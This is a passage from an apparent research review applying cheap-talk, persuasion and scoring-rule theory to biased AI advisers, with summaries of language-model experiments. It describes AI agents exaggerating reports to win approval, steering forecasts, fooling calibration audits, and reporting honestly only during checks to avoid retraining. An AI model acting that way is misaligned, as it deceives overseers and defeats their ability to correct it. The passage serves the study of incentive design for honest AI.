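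No penalty of this kind makes the reports fully revealing, because inflated reports always run up against the top of the scale. A more practical difficulty is that the company needs a standard of truth to measure lies against. *Truth and Deception* (2026) studies a sender whose language can't fully express what it knows. A heavier penalty for departing from the literal meaning reduces the bias in the sender's messages but also makes it pass on more of the language's own errors. For instance, if the company's forms group all spare parts together, strict enforcement makes the sender use that category accurately even when it is the wrong one. The penalty also gives the sender a reason to choose lies that auditors are less likely to catch. Kartik's model leaves this out because k is fixed.

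*Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) considers senders who lose utility when their reports depart from a private standard, such as an auditor's internal score. A small loss can bring communication close to full revelation, but with no loss the model reduces to cheap talk. The loss can also pull reports towards a poor standard, and sender and receiver both prefer cheap talk when their interests are close enough.

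### Persuasion, where the adviser commits

In the theory of persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow developed in 2011, the adviser publicly commits to a rule for what it will reveal before it learns the truth. Suppose the company is deciding whether to buy an extra machine. There is a 30% chance that it needs one, buying an unneeded machine is as bad as failing to buy a needed one, and the agent always wants the purchase. Under cheap talk, the agent recommends buying regardless of what it knows, so the company ignores it and never buys.

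Now suppose the agent commits to recommending the purchase whenever the company needs the machine and in three-sevenths of the cases where it doesn't. It then recommends the purchase in 30% + 30% = 60% of cases, and half of those recommendations are right, which is just enough for the company to follow them. The agent gets its purchase 60% of the time, but the company still makes the wrong choice in 30% of cases, the same as with no adviser.

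*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) sets out the general result behind this. If the adviser's payoff is plotted against the receiver's belief, the most the adviser can get is the height, at the receiver's initial belief, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. Here the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the belief reaches 50%, so the curve starts as a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and its height at 30% is 0.6.

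In the spending problem, the adviser's ability to commit has the opposite effect. The agent's expected loss is the company's loss plus b² under any rule, so an agent that could commit would choose complete honesty and cut its own loss from 0.041 to 0.01. The company loses 0.031 only because the agent can't commit. Whether a designer should want an AI adviser to be able to commit therefore depends on the adviser's goals.

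In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study how much a human can gain from an AI adviser that commits in this way. The human tries to correctly guess as many bits of a string as possible, and the AI is rewarded for each guess of 1. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the human does at most 1.5 times as well as with no adviser. If the bits are independent, the human gains nothing, as in the machine example. The largest gain in their examples is about 26%, for a string of six bits. A misaligned adviser can therefore help the human, but only when the facts it benefits from revealing are informative about those it benefits from hiding.

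*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a cheap talk model because a language model sees the relevant facts before it speaks and can't commit to a rule that others can verify. But a company that keeps a language model unchanged can estimate its rule by asking it thousands of questions to which the company already knows the answers. This comes close to commitment as long as the language model behaves the same way in real use, so it isn't obvious whether cheap talk or a model with commitment better suits an AI adviser.

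### Limiting what the adviser can say

UK AISI lists as an open problem whether a designer could get more information from a manipulative adviser by limiting the form of its messages. Under pure cheap talk, a limit can't improve the best equilibrium, because any equilibrium with a small vocabulary is also an equilibrium with a larger one if the company treats the extra words as synonyms. A limit can do harm when the bias is small. For example, with a bias of 0.01, restricting the agent to two words raises the company's loss from 0.003 to 0.021.

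Limiting an adviser's options can help when the adviser commits in advance to what it will report. In the machine example, suppose the agent must commit either to always handing over the complete stock records or to always saying nothing. Handing over the records leads to a purchase 30% of the time and saying nothing never does, so the agent chooses the records, and the company never makes a mistake. The rule works because it prevents the agent from mixing good recommendations with bad ones, but the company must be able to tell that the records are complete.

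### Evidence that the adviser can withhold but not forge

Records that an agent can't forge are useful even without commitment. Suppose the purchasing agent, after learning θ, can either show the company records that prove it or keep quiet. If the agent keeps quiet for some set of values of θ, the company responds to silence by spending the average of that set. The agent would then do better by showing the records when θ is the highest value in the set. Once it does, it has the same reason to show them at the next highest value, and so on. In the end the company treats silence as a sign that θ is 0, and the agent shows the records whenever θ is higher. Kartik traces this argument to papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Unlike cheap talk, showing records works however large the bias is.

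The company can treat vague statements similarly. If the agent proves only that θ is between 0.1 and 0.3, the company should assume 0.1.

This scepticism makes sense only if the company knows which way the agent wants to mislead it and knows that the agent has the evidence. If the records are sometimes missing, the company may be unable to tell an agent that is withholding them from one that has none. A designer could therefore gain more by having an AI adviser's tools keep tamper-proof logs than by asking the adviser for franker summaries.

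### How language models behave as advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested language models as the sender in Crawford and Sobel's exact game. They told eight models the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked each for a message to the receiver. Each combination of model, bias and prompt used the same 200 randomly drawn states, for 39,569 calls in all. They measured how much the messages revealed about the state, on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation.

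| Bias | Measured informativeness | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. As the theory predicts, the models revealed less when the bias was larger, but they still revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. Almost all of them stated the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. It made little difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its own payoff.

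The experimenters also told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The formula is probably in the training data, so the reasoning models may have recalled it rather than derived it. *Information Bargaining* (2025) reports a similar split after comparing five models with published theory on persuasion. Only two matched the theory closely enough to pass, and both were reasoning models.

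The experiment doesn't show that the models are honest. The receiver was a statistical program, fitted to the messages afterwards, that learned to subtract the bias. Against such a receiver, the sender's loss is b² if it states θ + b and larger if it uses the equilibrium's intervals, so the models had no reason to be vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them. Stating θ + b is also what a selfish adviser would do if it expected the company to take its number at face value. And the bias came from a prompt, which may affect a model quite differently from a preference acquired in training.

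In a 2006 laboratory study, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found that people also reveal too much in these games. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) reports the same tendency in language models playing a party game where players must identify an impostor without giving away a secret word. The models identified the impostor but gave away the word, and they won far less often than even trivial strategies would have.

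Other experiments did find lying, but mostly about what the model itself was going to do. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) tests whether 18 models send messages that misstate their own choice, such as choosing A but telling the other player they chose B. In a game about sustaining a shared resource, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) finds that models began to deceive their neighbours unprompted. Explicit permission increased the deception, and a record of past actions made it less effective.

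Messages can also change a model's behaviour when neither player has private information about the game. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play ten-round games, with or without exchanging one-sentence messages before each round. The messages cut the rate at which models switched actions from 63.8% to 18.9%. Two of the four models account for most of the effect, since they switched almost every round without messages. This differs from cheap talk about private information, but it suggests that a designer shouldn't assume a message affects an AI receiver only through what it reveals.

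### Advisers shaped by training

If training halves the purchasing agent's bias from 0.1 to 0.05, the company's best-case loss falls from 0.031 to 0.016. But training can also teach a system to act more strategically. Cheng and You rewarded a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, for shifting another model's opinion on disputed claims, and it became about as persuasive as much larger models. The receiver stayed fixed during training, so it could not learn to discount what it heard, as a company would.

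*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) models a sender that learns entirely from rewards. The sender keeps a running estimate of what each message earns in each state, usually sends the one with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. The receiver always knows the sender's current habits and responds as well as it can. When the two have the same goal, babbling can't last. If one message happens to become slightly more common in one state, the receiver's response to it shifts towards that state, and the sender earns more by using it there. In all 1,000 simulated runs with 21 states that began from babbling, communication eventually achieved at least 98% of the possible gain.

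When the sender is biased, the learning never settles. Calvano and colleagues prove that none of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria is stable once the bias is large enough to matter on their grid of states. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender uses the same message for all the highest states. In each lower state, the sender switches to the message of a higher state, until the message once used in the lowest state is almost out of use. The receiver then no longer associates that message with any particular state, so the sender starts using it in the middle states, and the cycle repeats. Both sides still do better on average than in the best equilibrium.

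This is encouraging for a company that can keep up with the changing language. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver who learns more slowly than the sender would benefit less. Their sender is a far simpler learner than a language model, and the model gives it no reason to care about being trained.

A system that does care has a reason to look honest. Suppose the company takes reports at face value, checks them for m months, and retrains the agent to have no bias as soon as it catches an exaggeration. The agent's bias is 0.1, so by its present preferences it loses 0.01 in each month that the company spends exactly θ and nothing in each month that it exaggerates successfully. If it exaggerates in the first month, the company retrains it and it loses 0.01 in every later month. If it reports honestly until the checks stop, it loses 0.01 in each of the m months and nothing afterwards.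 The agent therefore does better by reporting honestly during the checks whenever it expects more than one month without them, however long they last. The company would learn nothing about the bias from m months of perfect reports.

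## Rewarding accurate reports with scoring rules

If the company can check the agent's report later, it can penalise the agent according to the size of its error. Suppose the company promises to spend whatever amount m the purchasing agent reports, and learns the right level θ at the end of the month. It then adds −k(m − θ)² to the agent's reward, where k sets the weight on accuracy. The agent minimises (m − θ − b)² + k(m − θ)², so it reports θ + b/(1 + k), and the company loses b²/(1 + k)².

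With a bias of 0.1 and k = 1, the loss is 0.0025, compared with 0.01 when the agent chooses freely and 0.031 under cheap talk. With k = 9, it is 0.0001. The company doesn't need to know the bias, whereas in Kartik's model it had to know it to discount inflated reports. It doesn't need a perfect measurement of θ either. Random error that averages zero adds the same amount to the expected penalty whatever the agent reports, so the best report stays the same. Systematic error is worse, because if the accounts always overstate the company's needs, the agent can reduce its expected penalty by overstating them too.

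### What makes a scoring rule proper

Many useful reports are probabilities. Suppose the agent believes that a delivery will arrive on time with probability p, and reports q. A scoring rule S(q, ω) sets the agent's reward once the company knows whether the delivery was on time (ω = 1) or late (ω = 0). The rule is proper if, for every p, reporting q = p maximizes the agent's expected score, and strictly proper if q = p is the only report that does.

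An obvious rule fails this test. If the company pays q for a delivery that is on time and 1 − q for one that is late, an agent with a belief of 0.6 expects 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, so it reports 1. The quadratic score, also called the Brier score, pays −(q − ω)² instead. Its expected value is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The agent's report doesn't affect the last term, so reporting q instead of p lowers its expected score by exactly (q − p)². Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which equals the logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to the actual outcome.

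### When the agent wants approval

Suppose the agent may place an unusual order only if it reports at least a 0.7 chance of success, and it believes the chance is 0.6. Reporting 0.7 lowers its expected score by 0.1² = 0.01. If approval is worth more than 0.01 to the agent, in the same units as the score, it will lie.

More generally, an agent that values approval at s exaggerates whenever its belief falls short of the threshold by less than √s. If s is 0.04, every agent with a belief between 0.5 and 0.7 reports 0.7. If the company multiplied the score by 100, the range would shrink to between 0.68 and 0.7, but no finite multiple would eliminate it.

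In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study an agent that chooses an action and reports its chance of success. The agent earns a strictly proper score and, if the report wins approval, the reward for the task. They prove that the agent can't do all three of the following on every task: choose the action with the highest reward, report its exact chance of success, and win approval. The main assumption is that on some tasks the highest-reward action's chance of success is below the approval threshold. Almost the whole proof is that an honest report then fails to win approval. If the threshold is sharp, the agent can achieve any two of the three, although reporting honestly and always winning approval also requires every task to have a safe action that is reliable enough to pass.

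The theorem is less alarming than its name suggests, because an approval rule is meant to stop some actions and a designer has no reason to want an agent that always wins approval. The results on the size of the lie and the difficulty of detecting it are more useful. When the probability of approval rises smoothly with the report, the agent exaggerates by roughly the value of approval times the slope of the approval rule, divided by twice the weight on the score. By Lovén and colleagues' formula, a company needs about 600 observations to detect an exaggeration of 0.1 if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the exaggeration. Detecting an exaggeration of 0.01 takes a hundred times as many.

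Common calibration audits can miss inaccurate reports. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half its tasks and a 55% chance on the rest, but always reports 0.75. An auditor who collects all the reports of 0.75 will find that three-quarters of those tasks succeeded, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated. Its reports also pass the 0.7 threshold every time, including on the tasks with a 55% chance of success, which should have been stopped. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to this weaker kind of calibration, but such reports are no use for deciding which tasks to approve.

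A company that knows the value of approval, s, can still make the right decisions, even though many reports will be false. If s is 0.04 and the company wants to approve tasks with at least a 0.7 chance of success, it should set the threshold at 0.9. Agents with beliefs between 0.7 and 0.9 will exaggerate to reach the threshold and get approved. An agent with a belief of 0.69 would have to exaggerate by 0.21, which would lower its expected score by 0.044, more than the 0.04 it would gain from approval, so it reports honestly and is rejected. Lovén and colleagues prove that a raised threshold of this kind is optimal under the quadratic score, provided that approval is worth the same on every task and the agent can't switch to a different action. If s is above 0.09, no threshold works, because reports can't exceed 1 and some agents with beliefs below 0.7 would gain by reporting 1.

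The result also depends on limiting the designer to a score and an approval rule. With a freer choice of rewards, the company could subtract s from the agent's reward for each approval, leaving the agent nothing to gain by lying. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scoring rules for forecasters who have a stake of this kind in the decision. But if the deduction is too small by 0.01, agents up to 0.1 below the threshold still have a reason to exaggerate, so the company has to know fairly precisely how much approval is worth to the system.

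Lovén and colleagues suggest two other solutions. In the first, the agent commits to honest reports and hands doubtful tasks to a competent delegate, but this assumes that something can enforce the honesty. In the second, a separate critic makes the report and is rewarded only for accuracy. The critic must know as much about the chance of success as the agent does. It must also have no preference about approval, which a designer can't assume if the critic is a copy of the agent.

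They also ran an experiment with 540 configurations that selected the best of several sampled answers. It confirmed all five hypotheses, and they replicated it on two more model families. Selecting among sampled answers shows that the reward favors inflated ones, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would learn over a long training run.

### Forecasts that influence decisions

A forecaster that cares only about its score can also mislead. Suppose supplier A delivers on time with probability 0.5 and supplier B with probability 0.25. The company asks for a forecast for each, orders from the supplier with the higher forecast, and scores only that forecast. If it reports honestly, the forecaster expects a penalty of p(1 − p), where p is the chosen supplier's probability of delivering on time. This is 0.25 for A and 0.19 for B, so the forecaster prefers the company to use B and can make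 it do so by reporting 0.2 for A. The company never discovers the lie, because it never orders from A. As *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains, an ordinary proper score fails here because the company chooses only one supplier and so can check only one of the forecasts.

The example comes from Othman and Sandholm (2010), who used a logarithmic score. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such lies when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the option that looks best. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, connects this to forecasts that change what they predict, such as an inflation forecast that alters what consumers buy. Asking for a separate forecast for each possible response removes that influence, but the forecaster can then influence which response the company chooses.

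One solution, from Chen and colleagues, is to choose every option with some positive probability P(a) and divide the score by that probability. If S(a) is the expected score of the forecast for option a, the forecaster's expected reward is

Σ P(a) × S(a)/P(a) = Σ S(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice and does best by being honest about every option. But the company must sometimes take options it knows to be bad, and the score for an option with a probability of one in a thousand must be multiplied by a thousand. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking such options, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

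Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's decision scoring rules work more like selling the agent shares in the project. The agent recommends an option and then buys shares that pay out according to how well that option turns out for the company. The price schedule is the same for every option. Suppose an on-time delivery is worth 1, the agent can buy fractions of a share, and the price per share at each point equals the number already bought. An agent that expects a value of u buys u shares, which cost u²/2 in total. It expects them to pay u², for a profit of u²/2. The agent therefore recommends supplier A, where it expects to make 0.125, over supplier B, where it expects to make 0.031. Its purchase of half a share reveals that it expects a value of 0.5 from A.

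The penalty of −k(m − θ)² on the purchasing agent works similarly, since it gives the agent a stake of k in the company's loss. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that rules of this kind can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended option. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would bring back the preference for predictable outcomes. The company also has to specify and measure what it values, which is often the hardest part of alignment. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes the decision-maker's preferences or its ability to report them honestly.

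Hudson's own solution uses two or more forecasters and pays each its score minus the average score of the others. With two, the payments always sum to zero. The company uses the more favourable forecast for each supplier and picks the supplier with the best one. Suppose both forecasters report 0.2 for A, and the company chooses B. They earn the same score on B, so each is paid zero. If one switches to the honest 0.5, the company chooses A, and that forecaster beats the other by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. Overstating B doesn't help either, because the other forecaster can then profit by being honest about B. Choosing a more predictable supplier raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the company towards one.

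Hudson proves that under zero-sum scoring, in every equilibrium, the company chooses its favourite option and all the forecasters report honestly on that option. No other scoring rule achieves this without singling out particular actions, outcomes or forecasters, so a designer shouldn't expect the right incentives to arise by accident. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their payments.

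Hudson tested the idea on small simulated problems with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let training exploit each forecast's effect on the decision. Under ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about whichever action the simulated user took, but their accuracy across all actions rose and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation from models that had already learned it. A version that compared two different forecasts from the same model removed it faster and more completely than training that only stopped rewarding it. These tests show that zero-sum scoring can change what a learning system does, though the models tested were far simpler than a language model.

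### Scoring reports without knowing the truth

Sometimes the company never learns the truth, for example when it asks an AI system about its own preferences or about a problem that nobody can check. It can still compare the reports of several agents. Rewarding them for agreeing works poorly, because an agent that has seen something unusual will expect the others to disagree and will hide what it saw.

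Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays an agent for how well its report predicts another agent's report. Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two agents and a state that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In state 1, both agents are of type H. In state 0, one of them, chosen at random, is of type H and the other is of type L. An agent of type H therefore believes that its partner is H with probability 2/3. An agent of type L is certain that its partner is H, so a reward for matching reports would make it lie and report H.

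Bergemann and colleagues instead treat each report as a forecast of the partner's report and apply a quadratic score. If β(j) is the probability of the partner's actual report j under the reported type, the score is 2β(j) minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all the partner's possible reports.

| Report | Score if partner reports H | Score if partner reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
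| L | 1 | −1 |

If its partner is honest, an agent of type H expects (2/3)(7/9) + (1/3)(1/9) = 5/9 from telling the truth and (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(−1) = 1/3 from lying. An agent of type L expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. Each type therefore expects to lose 2/9 by lying.

The scheme can also control the agents' actions. In the example, the designer wants both agents to choose the action, 0 or 1, that matches the state, but each agent always prefers action 1. The designer multiplies the score by a scale Λ, subtracts the value that the reported type places on the chosen action, and forbids every action outside the plan. The agents then have no reason to prefer action 1, and their honest reports reveal the state.

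Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any plan the agents can carry out, as long as there are finitely many types and no two types of the same agent have the same beliefs about the other agents. Let δ be the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs, and let M be the most that two types can differ in how they value the same outcome. A lie lowers the agent's score by at least Λδ and brings a gain of at most M, so any scale Λ of at least M/δ is enough. In the example, M is zero because both types want the same thing, so any positive scale works.

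When types want different things, the required scale Λ grows without limit as their beliefs converge. If M is 1 and two such types believe that their partner is H with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51, δ is 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002, and Λ must be 5,000. If the probabilities differ by 0.001, Λ must be 500,000.

Large rewards may require no money in training, but they are noisy. With Λ at 5,000, an honest agent with a belief of 0.51 gets 200 more when its partner reports H than when its partner reports L, but honesty earns only 1 more than lying on average. A system that learns from experience might need around ten thousand rounds to detect that difference.

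The designer must also know each type's beliefs about the others. An agent expects the highest score from reporting the type whose assumed beliefs are closest to its own. If the designer's figures for both types are too high by slightly more than 0.005, an agent whose true belief is 0.51 does better by claiming to be the other type, and scaling up the score increases its gain from lying. The section "When the AI's beliefs and alignment are unknown: robust mechanisms" covers mechanisms that don't require the designer to know these beliefs.

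Dishonest reporting can also be an equilibrium. In the two-type example, one agent can always report H and the other always L, whatever their real types. Neither gains by changing its report alone. The designer then always recommends action 0 and is right only half the time. The agents could reach this outcome without any agreement. Collusion raises further problems for the approach in "Using several AI systems with opposed interests".

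### Peer scores for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, avoid the need for known beliefs by having a language model estimate them. Several models answer a question. Another model, called an expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer, without judging whether either is true. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, summed over all the other answers and all the experts.

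If all the models have the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. This is because the expected score of an honest answer measures how much information the answer contains about the other answers, and distorting an answer can't add information.

Models trained on different data may have different beliefs. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same population. For example, suppose there are four possible answers, learning one answer changes the probability of another by a factor of at most 2.7, and two models' initial probabilities also differ by at most that factor. Their condition then requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts to keep the gain from lying below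 0.1 with 95% confidence. Their main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem does not explain its success.

In that experiment, the participants were copies of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had instructions to deceive. The expert, SmolLM-135M, was about sixty times smaller. The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, from mathematics to law. Qiu and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results. They first trained Llama on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on ratings from a model that judged the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

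In separate tests, judges did worse than guessing when they rated deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scores still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert relies more heavily on the answer it sees than a stronger expert would, because it can't work out the answer itself. An honest answer therefore helps it more, and a deceptive one misleads it more. They found the same pattern with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, not through instructions to lie.

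The method works better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between peer scores and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still mostly scored higher, even when most participants were deceptive. The choice of expert also had less predictable effects. Honest answers beat deceptive ones on 80% of questions for one pairing of expert and participants but only 44% for another. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing experts on questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some ground truth.

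They interpret the training result as evidence that peer scores remain reliable under optimisation. But they computed the scores before training began, so the model could not try out answers, see how they scored and learn to fool the expert. A system whose answers receive peer scores during training could, and that case matters most to a designer who fears strategic behaviour.

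## Using several AI systems with opposed interests

Peer scoring compares the reports of several AI systems without using information about how their interests differ. A designer who knows something about those differences can set the systems against one another, which can make even badly biased systems useful.

Suppose the company listens to two purchasing agents that both know the right spending level θ, and then decides what to spend. With one agent whose bias is 0.1, cheap talk leaves the company with a loss of at least 0.031, but with two agents the loss can fall to zero.

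### Two advisers and one number

Honest reports are an equilibrium if both agents have a bias of 0.1, they report at the same time, and the company spends the lower of the two figures. If one agent reports θ, the other can't raise spending by exaggerating, and it doesn't want to lower spending. This holds even though both agents would like to mislead the company in the same direction. *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (2015), in its review of earlier work, notes that simultaneous reports can reveal everything when the two biases have the same sign.

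The result changes if the second agent hears the first. The first can then report θ + 0.05, and the second will confirm it because it also wants higher spending. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) finds that consulting two experts in turn never helps when both lean the same way. A company with two similarly biased advisers should therefore collect their reports separately.

Krishna and Morgan found that when the experts lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, but one statement from each can't reveal θ completely. Suppose the first agent wants the company to spend 0.1 more than θ, and the second wants it to spend 0.1 less. The company spends the first agent's figure unless the second objects, in which case it spends 0.2 less than that figure. If θ is 0.5 and the first agent says so, the second gains nothing by objecting, because 0.3 and 0.5 are equally far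 from its preferred level of 0.4. The second does gain by objecting to any exaggeration, but the first can allow for this by claiming 0.8. The second then objects, and the company spends 0.6, which is what the first agent wanted.

Krishna and Morgan show that a longer debate, in which the experts can rebut each other, may solve this problem and reveal everything they know. But opposition helps only up to a point. An earlier version of their paper (1999) concludes that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value".

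These examples assume that both agents see the same θ. If each makes small errors, their honest reports will differ, and the lower one will tend to be below θ. This problem may be manageable. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) cites a result by Ambrus and Lu that, if the range of possible states is large enough, some equilibria come arbitrarily close to full revelation even when advisers are imperfectly informed.

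### Asking each adviser about the right thing

Most decisions involve more than one number. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that in such decisions two advisers can usually reveal everything they know, however large the conflict of interest.

Suppose the company has to set one budget for parts and another for freight, and its loss is the sum of the two squared errors. Agent A wants 0.2 too much for each. Agent B wants 0.2 too much for parts and 0.2 too little for freight. A therefore wants to inflate the total but has no reason to distort the difference between the budgets, while the reverse is true of B. The company asks A only for the difference and B only for the total, and works out both budgets from the two answers.

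If A lies so that parts get t too much and freight t too little, its own loss is

(t − 0.2)² + (−t − 0.2)² = 2t² + 0.08,

which is smallest when t is zero. A larger bias would raise the constant and leave the best t unchanged.

Each bias can be drawn as an arrow, and the company can trust an adviser about movements at right angles to that adviser's arrow. Two advisers are enough for a two-part decision unless their arrows lie along the same line, so under this scheme exactly opposite biases are no better than identical ones.

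The company has to know the direction of each bias but not its size. If A's bias is really 0.25 for parts and 0.15 for freight, A distorts the difference until parts get 0.05 too much and freight 0.05 too little. The company loses 0.005, compared with 0.085 if A set both budgets itself. The company also needs a rule for inconsistent answers. If neither budget can exceed 1, for example, a total of 2 and a difference of 0.5 can't both be right.

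### Competition among AI providers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for advisers that commit in advance to how they will answer, as a developer roughly does by releasing a fixed model. The machine example from the discussion of persuasion, where the company has a 30% chance of needing an extra machine, shows how the result works.

Agent A gets 1 if the company decides correctly and a further 2 if it buys. Agent B gets 1 if the company decides correctly and a further 2 if it doesn't buy. So A always wants the company to buy, and B always wants it not to. If the company consults only A, it is wrong in 30% of cases, as before. If it consults only B, it is also wrong in 30% of cases, because B keeps quiet and the company never buys.

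With both agents, the company always decides correctly in equilibrium. The agents' payoffs add up to 2, plus another 2 whenever the company decides correctly. Suppose the company sometimes decided wrongly in equilibrium. If either agent switched to complete honesty, the company would always decide correctly and the agents' combined payoff would rise. At least one agent would gain by switching, so the original situation wasn't an equilibrium.

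Collina and colleagues generalise this to any number of providers. Let Uᵢ(a, y) be provider i's payoff when the user takes action a in state y, and let u(a, y) be the user's payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume there are non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. In other words, some weighted average of the providers' payoffs tracks the user's, even if no single provider's does. The user's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium is then at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned provider would deliver.

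In one version of the theorem, the user talks to all the providers, and the theorem requires that an aligned provider could lead the user to the best action. Another version drops this requirement because the user tests every provider and then deals only with the best. A third allows for a user who makes mistakes in choosing actions, but it adds error terms and a condition on how the user's information overlaps with the providers'.

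The condition is plausible when biases cancel. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several models, each of which aims for good treatment but favours one manufacturer's drugs. The condition fails when every provider is biased in the same direction, since no weighting can cancel the bias. Collina and colleagues also show that it probably holds if each provider tries to match the user's payoff but misses by an independent random error. But with ten actions and ten states, their formula requires about 415 models to be 95% sure of an ε of 0.1, and the user could still lose 0.2.

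Fewer models may be enough if the weights suit the user. To test this, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, representing a human, and under 100 rewordings of it, representing imperfectly aligned models. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single model. When the target was average human ratings of films, the error was 71% to 75% lower, depending on how the weights were constrained. A simple average did worse than the best single model on the film ratings, so the weights matter. Weighted combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion polls better than the best single model did.

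These results support the assumption only in part. The theorem depends on the largest error over all actions and states, which can be large even when the average squared error is small. In the ethics test, the same model produced the target and the attempts to match it, so the test couldn't reveal a bias common to all models.

Collina and colleagues tested the theorem separately by computing equilibria for small games with up to six providers. The user's payoff never fell below the predicted minimum and was usually higher, and adding a second provider often produced most of the gain. No language model chose a strategy in these games. They acknowledge that finding an equilibrium is computationally hard and that they assume the user draws perfect inferences. They also expect cheap talk to become the more relevant model as AI agents carry more memory between sessions and so commit to less.

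### Coupled rewards

Opposed interests can also help when agents act instead of advising. Suppose the company lets two agents each set their own budget. Both budgets should equal θ, but the agents have biases of 0.2 and −0.2. Left alone, they spend θ + 0.2 and θ − 0.2, for a total loss of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the company knew the biases, it could correct each agent with a charge on spending. Bergemann and colleagues show what it can do when it knows only how the biases are related.

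They assume that the second bias is a known function of the first, b₂ = f(b₁), which falls as b₁ rises and passes through zero. Each agent's reward then depends on the gap D = a₂ − a₁ between the two actions. In the simplest case, where the biases are always equal and opposite, their formula gives both agents the reward

−(1/(2η) − 1/2)D²,

where η is a positive number that the company chooses. With η = 0.1, each agent loses 4.5D². The first agent now minimises (a₁ − θ − 0.2)² + 4.5(a₂ − a₁)², and the second minimises (a₂ − θ + 0.2)² + 4.5(a₂ − a₁)². The only equilibrium is a₁ = θ + 0.02 and a₂ = θ − 0.02, so the total loss is 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008, a hundredth of what it was. In general, the loss is η²(b₂ − b₁)²/2, which the company can make as small as it likes by reducing η. It never needs to observe θ or learn the size of the biases.

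A penalty for disagreement pushes the agents towards each other, but not necessarily towards θ. They end up near θ here because their biases cancel. For other functions f, the formula makes the two penalties unequal. For instance, if the second bias is always −2 times the first, the first agent must lose about 2.8D² and the second about 6.2D². In equilibrium, the gap divided by η equals b₂ − b₁, which identifies both biases, and the rewards correct for them.

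When the company is wrong about f, the correction is wrong too. The table below applies the penalty of 4.5D² to three pairs of biases. Only the first pair fits the assumption.

| Biases | Loss without coupling | Loss with coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0208 |
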